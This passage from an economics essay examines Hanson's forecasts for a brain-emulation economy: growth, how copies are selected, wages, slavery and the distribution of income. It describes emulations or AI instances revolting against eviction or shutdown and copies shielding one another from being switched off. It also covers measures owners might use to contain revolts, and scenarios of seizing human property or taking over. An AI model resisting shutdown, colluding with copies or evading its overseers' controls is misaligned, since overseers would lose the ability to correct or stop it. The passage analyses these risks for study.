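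The earliest forecast that anyone can check came from Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In his paper, Hanson cites them as expecting desktop computers to match the human brain in raw power in the mid-2020s, at which point computers might replace most human labour. He adds that, according to formal models, including his own, the economy might then double in about a year or less.

| Forecast | Reason | Date of the change | Doubling time afterwards |
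|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec and Kurzweil's date, with Hanson's growth model | Desktop computers match the brain | Mid-2020s | About a year, or less |
| Hanson, June 1998 | Growth modes | By about 2048 | One month to four years |
| Roodman | Continuous acceleration | 2047 (median) | Shrinks to zero |
| Hanson, 2008 | Growth modes, compared with brain growth | Around 2075 | A week to a month |
| Hanson, March 1998 | Rising investment | Around 2150 | Not given |

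World output is still growing by roughly 3 per cent a year in 2025 and 2026, which doubles it in about 23 years, compared with 100 per cent for an economy that doubles every year. The hardware forecast was much more accurate than the growth forecast. Erdil and Besiroglu's figures imply that about $15,000 of hardware could match the brain's estimated computing power in 2023. That is too expensive for an ordinary desktop computer but surprisingly close for a forecast from the 1990s, although software that could do every job didn't arrive with the hardware.

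Current growth gives little support to the nearest date, 2047, and it is too early to judge the later ones. In the simple form of Roodman's equation, the growth rate equals 1 divided by the product of *B* and the number of years left until output becomes infinite. If that were to happen in 2047, output should be growing by almost 9 per cent a year in 2026, about three times the actual rate. His full model includes random shocks, so growth could still catch up, but it would have to speed up soon and by a great deal.

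### Where emulations come in

The historical extrapolation doesn't identify emulations or any other technology as the cause of the next change, so Hanson had to make a separate case for machine intelligence in IEEE Spectrum. He pointed out that in rich countries farming, mining, energy and construction each make up only a small percentage of the economy, so an improvement in one of them can't transform the rest. Even radical nanotechnology would mainly reduce the cost of manufacturing capital, which he put at less than a tenth of American output. About two-thirds of income goes directly to wages, so a technology that replaces labour would affect nearly the whole economy.

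He thought making workers in factories could by itself double or quadruple growth rates, before counting the effect of cheaper computers. He wrote that machines only had to do "most important mental tasks" as well as people. Trained systems could meet that condition, and they could also run the factories in the printer argument and in Forethought's estimates.

However, automating "most" tasks is probably not enough for the economy to double every month. Suppose trained systems did 95 per cent of the work and only people could do the essential jobs that remained. If every product still needed the same amount of human work, people would have to double that work every month, and would be doing 4,096 times as much after a year. Accurate emulations would avoid this problem for mental work. Trained systems would have to learn the remaining jobs one by one, or people would have to find ways of producing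 things that didn't require those jobs.

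## Workers with human wants, and who owns them

An accurate emulation has a person's wants as well as their abilities. It gets bored, likes some colleagues more than others and would rather not die. Hanson's arguments about wages and growth rely little on these wants, but most of *The Age of Em* depends on them, because it predicts how emulations live, whom they trust and whether they leave human property alone.

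### How lenders choose the workers

In his 1994 essay, Hanson compares an emulation that considers making a copy to a parent who considers having a child. Both think about the cost, the life the newcomer could afford and how much they would like to have another such being around. But a child takes decades to grow up and shares only some of its parents' values. A copy can work at once and starts with all the values of the original, so selection among emulations can be very fast:

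1. As pay falls, only capable people who find life worth living even when it is hard still agree to be copied, like Ann in the example of the contract lawyers.
2. Lenders look for such people in advance, because they are the likeliest to repay a loan. They prefer people with extreme and adaptable values.
3. Soon nearly every new worker descends from a few originals.

Suppose one scanned person in a thousand agrees to be copied for work at the going wage and doubles in number every month, while the other 999 make no copies. After ten months, that person's copies are a narrow majority of the workforce. After twenty months, they are 99.9 per cent of it. By comparison, Hanson mentions the Hutterites, an American religious group whose families averaged nine children for a century. That rate multiplies a population by about 4.5 in each generation, so a thousandfold increase would take them more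 than a century.

If scanning a brain costs far more than copying an emulation, the first few dozen people scanned might fill almost every kind of job, since they would have the most experience and a proven record. Hanson used this to argue against political delay. Computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime, so the first emulations would start with faster hardware and cheaper copies, making it harder for latecomers to catch up.

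Lenders might also try to change workers' values directly, with the equivalent of drugs or even torture, and rerun each experiment from the same starting point. Hanson doesn't advocate this, but he expects someone would do it if it worked. He hopes human values vary enough to make it unnecessary.

### Why the keenest copiers lose

Hanson thinks selection would favour the people who most enjoy having copies, but only for a while, because every copy costs money. Over many generations of copies, the families that grow most are those that earn the highest long-run return on everything they buy, whether that is a new copy, a new skill or a holiday.

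For example, suppose two families each start with a million dollars. The first spends it all on 67 copies at $15,000 each and earns 10 per cent a year, because many of the copies have skills that few customers need. The second buys 33 copies, spends the rest on training and earns 25 per cent. If both keep dividing their money this way, the second family has more copies from the sixth year on. After twenty years, it has about six times as many copies and thirteen times as much wealth.

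Selection therefore removes spending that fails to raise long-run productivity, rather than making emulations as poor as possible. Workers would keep the rest that keeps them alert but lose idle afternoons. Hanson thinks the wish for children may be the hardest to remove because it is so deeply ingrained. Selection would still work against it, since raising a child would seldom be profitable when an adult copy costs so much less.

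Attitudes to death would change too. A copy might have a small chance of a large success but otherwise run out of money and lose its hardware. Some people would refuse this gamble. Others would see failure as no worse than forgetting a drunken party, since the original carries on and only the copy's recent experiences are lost. Hanson expects the second attitude to prevail.

This doesn't mean that a family should gamble everything. In a footnote, Hanson suggests that selection favours values that are roughly logarithmic in the returns from short, independent periods. In other words, families do best if they maximise the average of

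ln(wealth afterwards / wealth before).

If a project triples the stake half the time and otherwise loses it, the average result is a gain of 50 per cent, but a family that stakes everything ten times in a row has one chance in 1,024 of keeping any money. Under the logarithmic rule, the family stakes a quarter of its money each time, which typically gives growth of about 6 per cent per round. If it can spread its money over a thousand copies whose outcomes are independent, it can stake far more and hardly needs to care which copies fail. A family selected in this way would protect its total wealth but care little about losing individual members.

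All this assumes that families keep what they earn. If lenders or owners take the profit, selection favours whichever workers are profitable for them, and those workers may be quite different.

### Loans, families and retirement

In Hanson's scenario, a copy could take the hardware and refuse to repay the lender. He suggests that lenders could turn away any emulation whose family of copies includes a deliberate defaulter, or lend to the family as a whole. Courts would have to allow both practices. Similarly, the law could hold all copies responsible for a crime committed by any one of them, and families could insure against fines.

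Families would also matter in politics, since "one man, one vote" would give enormous power to anyone with a million copies. Hanson thinks large families could easily agree on candidates to represent them. In Slate Star Codex's 2016 *Book Review* of *The Age of Em*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander imagines families advising their members on love affairs. Before asking someone out, a copy could look up how often earlier copies of the same two people got on.

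An emulation that can't pay its rent faces eviction from its body and hardware. It may be able to resume later from a saved backup if someone pays. Emulations have a harder time establishing trust than people do, because an emulation may be able to consciously control its facial expressions, and torturing one leaves no physical evidence.

Alexander explains how such poor workers could still retire. A thousand copies can pool their savings and let all but one, chosen at random, stop running. Or one copy can live on its investments at the speed

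*rS*/*C*,

where *S* is its savings, *r* the yearly return and *C* the yearly cost of running at human speed. With $10, a return of 1 per cent and a cost of $100, it runs at a thousandth of human speed and experiences a week every nineteen years. If returns kept up with an economy that doubled every month, the same $10 would pay for more than four-fifths of human speed. The danger is that a war could destroy the hardware before a slow retiree had noticed any sign of it.

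Hanson has said that he prefers free emulations who rent or borrow their bodies, but he doesn't assume them. In his IEEE Spectrum article, he lists illegal workers, legal slaves, free tenants and free debtors as possibilities, depending on local politics, and says that his main conclusions hardly depend on which is most common. That is true of his conclusions about wages, but much less true of those about families that save and plan, since slaves have nothing to invest.

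### Would employers copy the most robot-like people?

Caplan accepts that employers would copy only a few people, but he thinks Hanson picks the wrong ones. On Econlib, he asks why they wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble, uncomplaining workaholics with little personal life. *The Age of Em* often predicts what emulations would do from what people usually do, which fails if the people scanned are very unusual. Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em* quotes him as saying that at least 90 per cent of the book's details would be wrong if employers copied robot-like people and treated them as slaves.

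Caplan thinks emulations would initially be enslaved. In a passage Hanson quotes in *Caplan Debate Status* (Overcoming Bias), Caplan says that most people wouldn't see emulations as human, so the law wouldn't either, and that humans would at first decide whom to copy and how the copies live. In an Econlib post (2016), he adds that, morals and law aside, employers' only selfish reason not to enslave workers is that they can't tell how much each one is able to do. If they set quotas too high, they punish people who did their best. An owner of emulations could run a few dozen copies under threat of death, see what they achieve and demand the same from all the others. Docile workers would be cheaper still, because owners wouldn't have to spend resources on frightening them. In another Econlib post (2016), Caplan points out that this is why slave owners used to send rebellious slaves to "breakers".

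Hanson replied that most people in history were not slaves, even when competition was strong, and that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine physical labour. He said the best comparison for emulations is the few hundred most productive people alive, and that nobody thinks torture would improve their work. Caplan answered on Econlib that these people can quit, whereas Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't, feared execution, and produced a bomb quickly. Hanson then read up on the economics of slavery and still found no reason to expect that all emulations would be slaves, let alone so docile that they lacked human personalities. However, Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objected that some statements in Hanson's summary were wrong and others open to dispute.

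Hanson's best argument comes from his own prediction about wages. Ann works for $20,000 a year, and her hardware costs $15,000, so an owner who enslaved her would save at most $5,000. The owner would also have to guard her and would lose whatever she does out of goodwill. Caplan's test under threat measures only what a copy can do in a short trial. It would work for drafting standard contracts, but it couldn't show an owner which copy will have a good idea next year.

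Caplan's point about docility holds even if the workers are free, because lenders and employers would prefer workers who cause no trouble. Hanson replied that docility matters little for most of his book. He is right about cooling, city size and the speed at which emulations run, but his chapters on love, friendship and politics depend on workers having private lives.

Alexander doubts that employers would have to find robot-like people, since they could make them. An emulation has no body to suffer side effects, and a damaged mind can be restored from a backup. Thousands of identical copies would be ideal subjects for experiments. He imagines stimulants that act only on the parts of the brain that control attention, and employers who can turn their workers' sense of reward on and off. Workers changed in this way would never want to think about anything except the task. He sees them as a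 step towards what he calls the "Ascended Economy", an idea he takes from the philosopher Nick Land, in which automated firms sell to one another and no person benefits.

This objection depends on how well employers understand the brain. Hanson's early emulations are black boxes, and when a reader wanted to remove their self-awareness, he replied that nobody knows of a part one could cut out while the rest still worked. But drugs already change people's attention and desire, though nobody fully understands the brain. The changes in Alexander's milder examples therefore seem likely if emulations ever exist and the law permits it. Such changes would make emulations less human but no less effective at lowering wages.

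### Alice, Bob and the debate of 2008

Docile workers would at least leave human property alone. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether ordinary workers would, among other things, in a blog debate in late 2008, later published as the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky believed that an artificial intelligence might improve itself very suddenly, which he called "foom". Hanson responded with the scenario he understood best in a post titled *Emulations Go Foom*.

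He expected dozens of groups to try to emulate a brain once a project with a one per cent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. After the first success, investors would pour in money, and since there probably aren't many ways to do it, the leader would seldom be much more than a year ahead. The leader might earn trillions, and its country might come to dominate the world as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution, but it couldn't simply take over.

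Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, thought copying would change this, because a project could scan experts who shared one ideology and soon have millions of workers with the same aims. He thought a government could choose loyal citizens, test copies of them to destruction, and regularly restore saved versions to keep their values from drifting. Hanson replied that twins quarrel and ideologues split into factions, and that profit-seeking firms would choose people for sanity and earning power. He compared Shulman's comments to "crazy paranoid rants" and warned that expecting a war tends to bring one about. Shulman said he would rather have treaties backed by inspections than trust the motives of whoever led the race. He also doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the technology would leave it in private hands.

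Shulman also thought a leader could increase its advantage by putting emulations to work on better emulation software. If *s* is the research done so far, *h* the hardware and *e*(*s*) the number of researchers that one unit of hardware can run, then

d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*(*s*).

He concluded that ten times as much hardware could turn steady progress into an explosion, but that doesn't follow for every *e*. If efficiency rises in proportion to past research, ten times the hardware makes research double ten times as fast, but the doubling time stays constant. An explosion requires efficiency to rise more than proportionally. Hanson objected that a firm's own emulations aren't free, because it gives up the rent others would pay for them. This is correct, but it doesn't help a rival who lacks the design. James Miller, an economist who also took part, gave the better reply that a rival with good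 prospects could borrow whatever it needed to catch up.

Their sharpest exchange was about eviction. Shulman imagined a Google server farm with millions of copies of a programmer called Alice, all experts in one programming language. When a new language replaces it, copies of Bob who have learned the new language do the work more cheaply. The Alices know that Google will soon evict them, and they have plenty of possible allies because most other emulations expect to be evicted one day too. Shulman argued that owners would lose their property unless they could make emulations obey even when it meant their death, and that anyone with such control could also use it to take over the world.

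Hanson answered that many societies have accepted mass slavery, starvation and the killing of the old without being totalitarian. "When life is cheap, death is cheap as well," he wrote. He also proposed ways to prevent revolts. Owners could

- install hardware that tracks and disables bodies due for repossession;
- introduce better versions slowly and keep copies that will become obsolete together apart;
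- train each family in several skills, so that it outlives any one of them;
- choose emulations that have never rebelled, even in simulated revolts;
- let other copies of the same mind own the hardware and switch it off.

If all this failed, owners might have to promise each emulation a cheap, slow retirement. Hanson thought cultures without such promises would have an advantage if they rarely suffered revolts.

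Several of these measures make it harder for emulations to act together without requiring much obedience from them. A bank that can repossess cars can't make the drivers invade a country. So Shulman was probably wrong to infer that enough control for eviction is also enough for conquest. But Hanson had to guess that some measure would work, and human owners would need it to work nearly everywhere.

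Shulman (2010) develops the idea further in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, arguing that competition would favour groups of copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. The argument has a parallel in biology. Under Hamilton's rule, a tendency to self-sacrifice spreads when the benefit to relatives, multiplied by their relatedness, exceeds the loss to the individual. Human siblings share about half their genes, so the benefit must be more than twice the loss. Copies share everything, so any gain to the group larger than the loss of one member is enough. An Alice who cared only about the group would accept eviction calmly if a retrained Alice took her place. Shulman thinks such groups could override human values more easily, but could also help to solve problems that require worldwide cooperation. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming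 Bias, Hanson treated the paper as support for the view that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world, which he had opposed in 2008.

### How long would humans keep their property?

*The Age of Em* offers "a reasonable hope" that humans become the retirees of the new world. People today don't rob the retired, partly because doing so would threaten laws everyone relies on and partly because many people have retired parents. Emulations who retire to slow speeds would have the same interests as humans, which might protect both groups.

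Caplan replied with a calculation. If each generation of emulations has a chance *p* of seizing human property, the chance that it happens within *n* generations is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p*, the risk per generation, at 0.5 per cent, Caplan gets a risk of about 40 per cent per human year, which requires 102 generations. At 1,000 times human speed, a year contains only 40 generations of 25 years each, so the risk is 18 per cent in one year and 33 per cent over two. He gives no evidence for the 0.5 per cent, and if *p* is 0.05 per cent, the risk in one year at that speed is 2 per cent.

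The formula also assumes that every generation faces a new and independent risk. But the real uncertainty may be whether emulations respect property at all, in which case the danger is greatest at the beginning and each peaceful generation is a reason to expect another. Still, Caplan is right that an arrangement that would last for centuries among people might fail within a human year. Hanson answered that he had offered a hope, not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what follows the year or two his book covers. At a public debate that October, Caplan understood Hanson to say there was a 30 per cent chance that emulations would exterminate mankind within a year. In a comment on Econlib (2016), Hanson wrote that he had meant at most 30 per cent.

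The hope has a weakness under Hanson's own account of peace. In 1994 he observed that short people don't kill tall people, because the two groups live together and some are friends, whereas segregated groups often do fight. He therefore advised integrating emulations as fully as possible and warned against treating them as property. But in his book, humans live far from the emulations' cities, and emulations would find it tedious to talk with someone who thinks a thousand times more slowly, so the friendships he relied on would be rare. Humans would then depend on shared laws, but Shulman pointed out that most genocides of the past century involved the murder and robbery of a minority that was richer than average.

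Caplan expects no revolt, because he thinks employers would have chosen docile workers. So his objection about robot-like workers, if correct, greatly weakens his own calculation.

### What replaces willingness to work

The company that owns a machine-learning system's weights pays for the hardware and collects the revenue. An instance has no inherited wealth, doesn't borrow or save, and isn't a tenant on the hardware it runs on. Instances therefore can't be selected for their willingness to work for little pay.

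Two other kinds of selection take its place. During training, the developer adjusts the weights towards answers that score well on tests or with human judges or other models. Customers' purchases then determine which finished systems run in large numbers and what developers build next. Both favour systems that look useful at a low price. Competition for long-run return continues among companies, since they keep the profits.

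Caplan's prediction about docility fits these systems better than it fits emulations, because developers can train for compliance directly instead of finding a compliant person. Alexander's altered minds also fit them better, because changing what a trained system pursues is an ordinary part of building it and doesn't require advances in neuroscience. But the developer has no life history to judge the system by. An employer who scans a reliable fifty-year-old lawyer knows how she behaved under many kinds of pressure that nobody designed as a test. The developer knows how the system behaved in training and in tests, and may have rewarded it for seeming compliant.

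Shulman's argument about groups of copies also applies to trained systems. Shulman (2010), in *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, states it for intelligent programs in general and compares the groups to social insects. Instances with the same weights share whatever dispositions training gave them, so they may act alike without first agreeing to. This weakens the last of Hanson's measures against revolt, because if one instance would help another avoid being switched off, a third instance with the same weights is a poor guard.

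In a footnote, Hanson extends his warning against treating workers as property to any artificial intelligence "capable of wanting to revolt". It is hard to say which systems that includes. In August 2025 Anthropic let two of its Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users. One of them, in tests before its release, had consistently avoided harmful tasks and tended to leave such conversations when it could. Anthropic said it was highly uncertain whether the models have any moral status.

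Tests of this kind can show that a system has stable preferences that affect what it does, but not that it minds anything, because a system trained on human writing and rewarded for refusing harmful requests would make the same choices whether or not it felt distress. The case that an emulation has feelings is stronger, because the emulation reproduces the processes that go with feelings in a person. However, Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* warns that even emulations might not be conscious.

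The answer would matter for wages only if it led to laws that gave trained systems a right to earn or to refuse work.

### Who gets the income

Hanson's claim that most people would prosper depends on what they own. In 1994 he assumed that most people hold about the same proportion of their wealth in each kind of capital, including shares in firms that lend to emulations. He also assumed that emulations use much of their earnings to repay those loans. Under these assumptions, people could stop working and still get richer.

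The condition can be written out. Suppose labour receives 60 per cent of income today, and someone earns the average wage and owns *s* times the average amount of capital. Later, wages fall to almost nothing, output is *g* times as large, and capital owned by humans receives a share *k* of it. If the human population stays the same, she is better off when

*s* > 0.6 / (*kg* − 0.4).

| Growth in output | Capital she needs if humans receive 80% of income | Capital she needs if humans receive 40% |
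|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.50 of the average | 1.5 times the average |
| 5 times | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| 10 times | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 100 times | 0.008 | 0.015 |

Fast growth makes even a small holding of capital enough to live on. But capital is distributed much more unequally than wages, and many people own almost none. The early years would be hardest for them, because wages may collapse before output has grown much.

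Hanson suggested that people could sell part of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. They would have to do it early, because once investors expected wages to collapse, they would pay very little for a share of them. He also predicted that some people would fail to diversify and later demand that politicians fix the mistake.

People must then keep their share, and *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* doubts that they could, because cleverer emulations should find ways to take all the income, leaving humans dependent on welfare. This could happen without theft or war, because selection for long-run return favours emulation families that reinvest nearly everything, while most humans would want to spend. If human wealth doubled every two months and the economy every month, humans would be 64 times richer after a year, but their share of all wealth would be a sixty-fourth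 of what it had been. Hanson accepts this and calls the likely result a "rich but marginalized lineage". Caplan thinks "marginalized" is the wrong word for people who own most of the world's assets, but they might not own most of them for long. Their smaller share would matter most when buying scarce things such as land, whose price could rise with the whole economy.

Trained systems don't save for themselves, so all the income goes to people, directly or through companies and governments. This means *k* in the table is close to one as long as humans control the systems, but which humans receive the money is an open question. If a few companies own the systems and most people hold no shares in them, total human income can grow enormously while most people become worse off.

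Hanson preferred taxing emulations and copies to banning them, with the proceeds going to those who would otherwise lose. He admitted that this tax would take from the poor to pay the relatively rich, if each copy counts as a person. A tax on trained systems doesn't have this drawback, because the owners pay it. But a government would still have to be able and willing to collect it from some of the richest companies in the world, and to pass the money on to people whose work the economy no longer needs.
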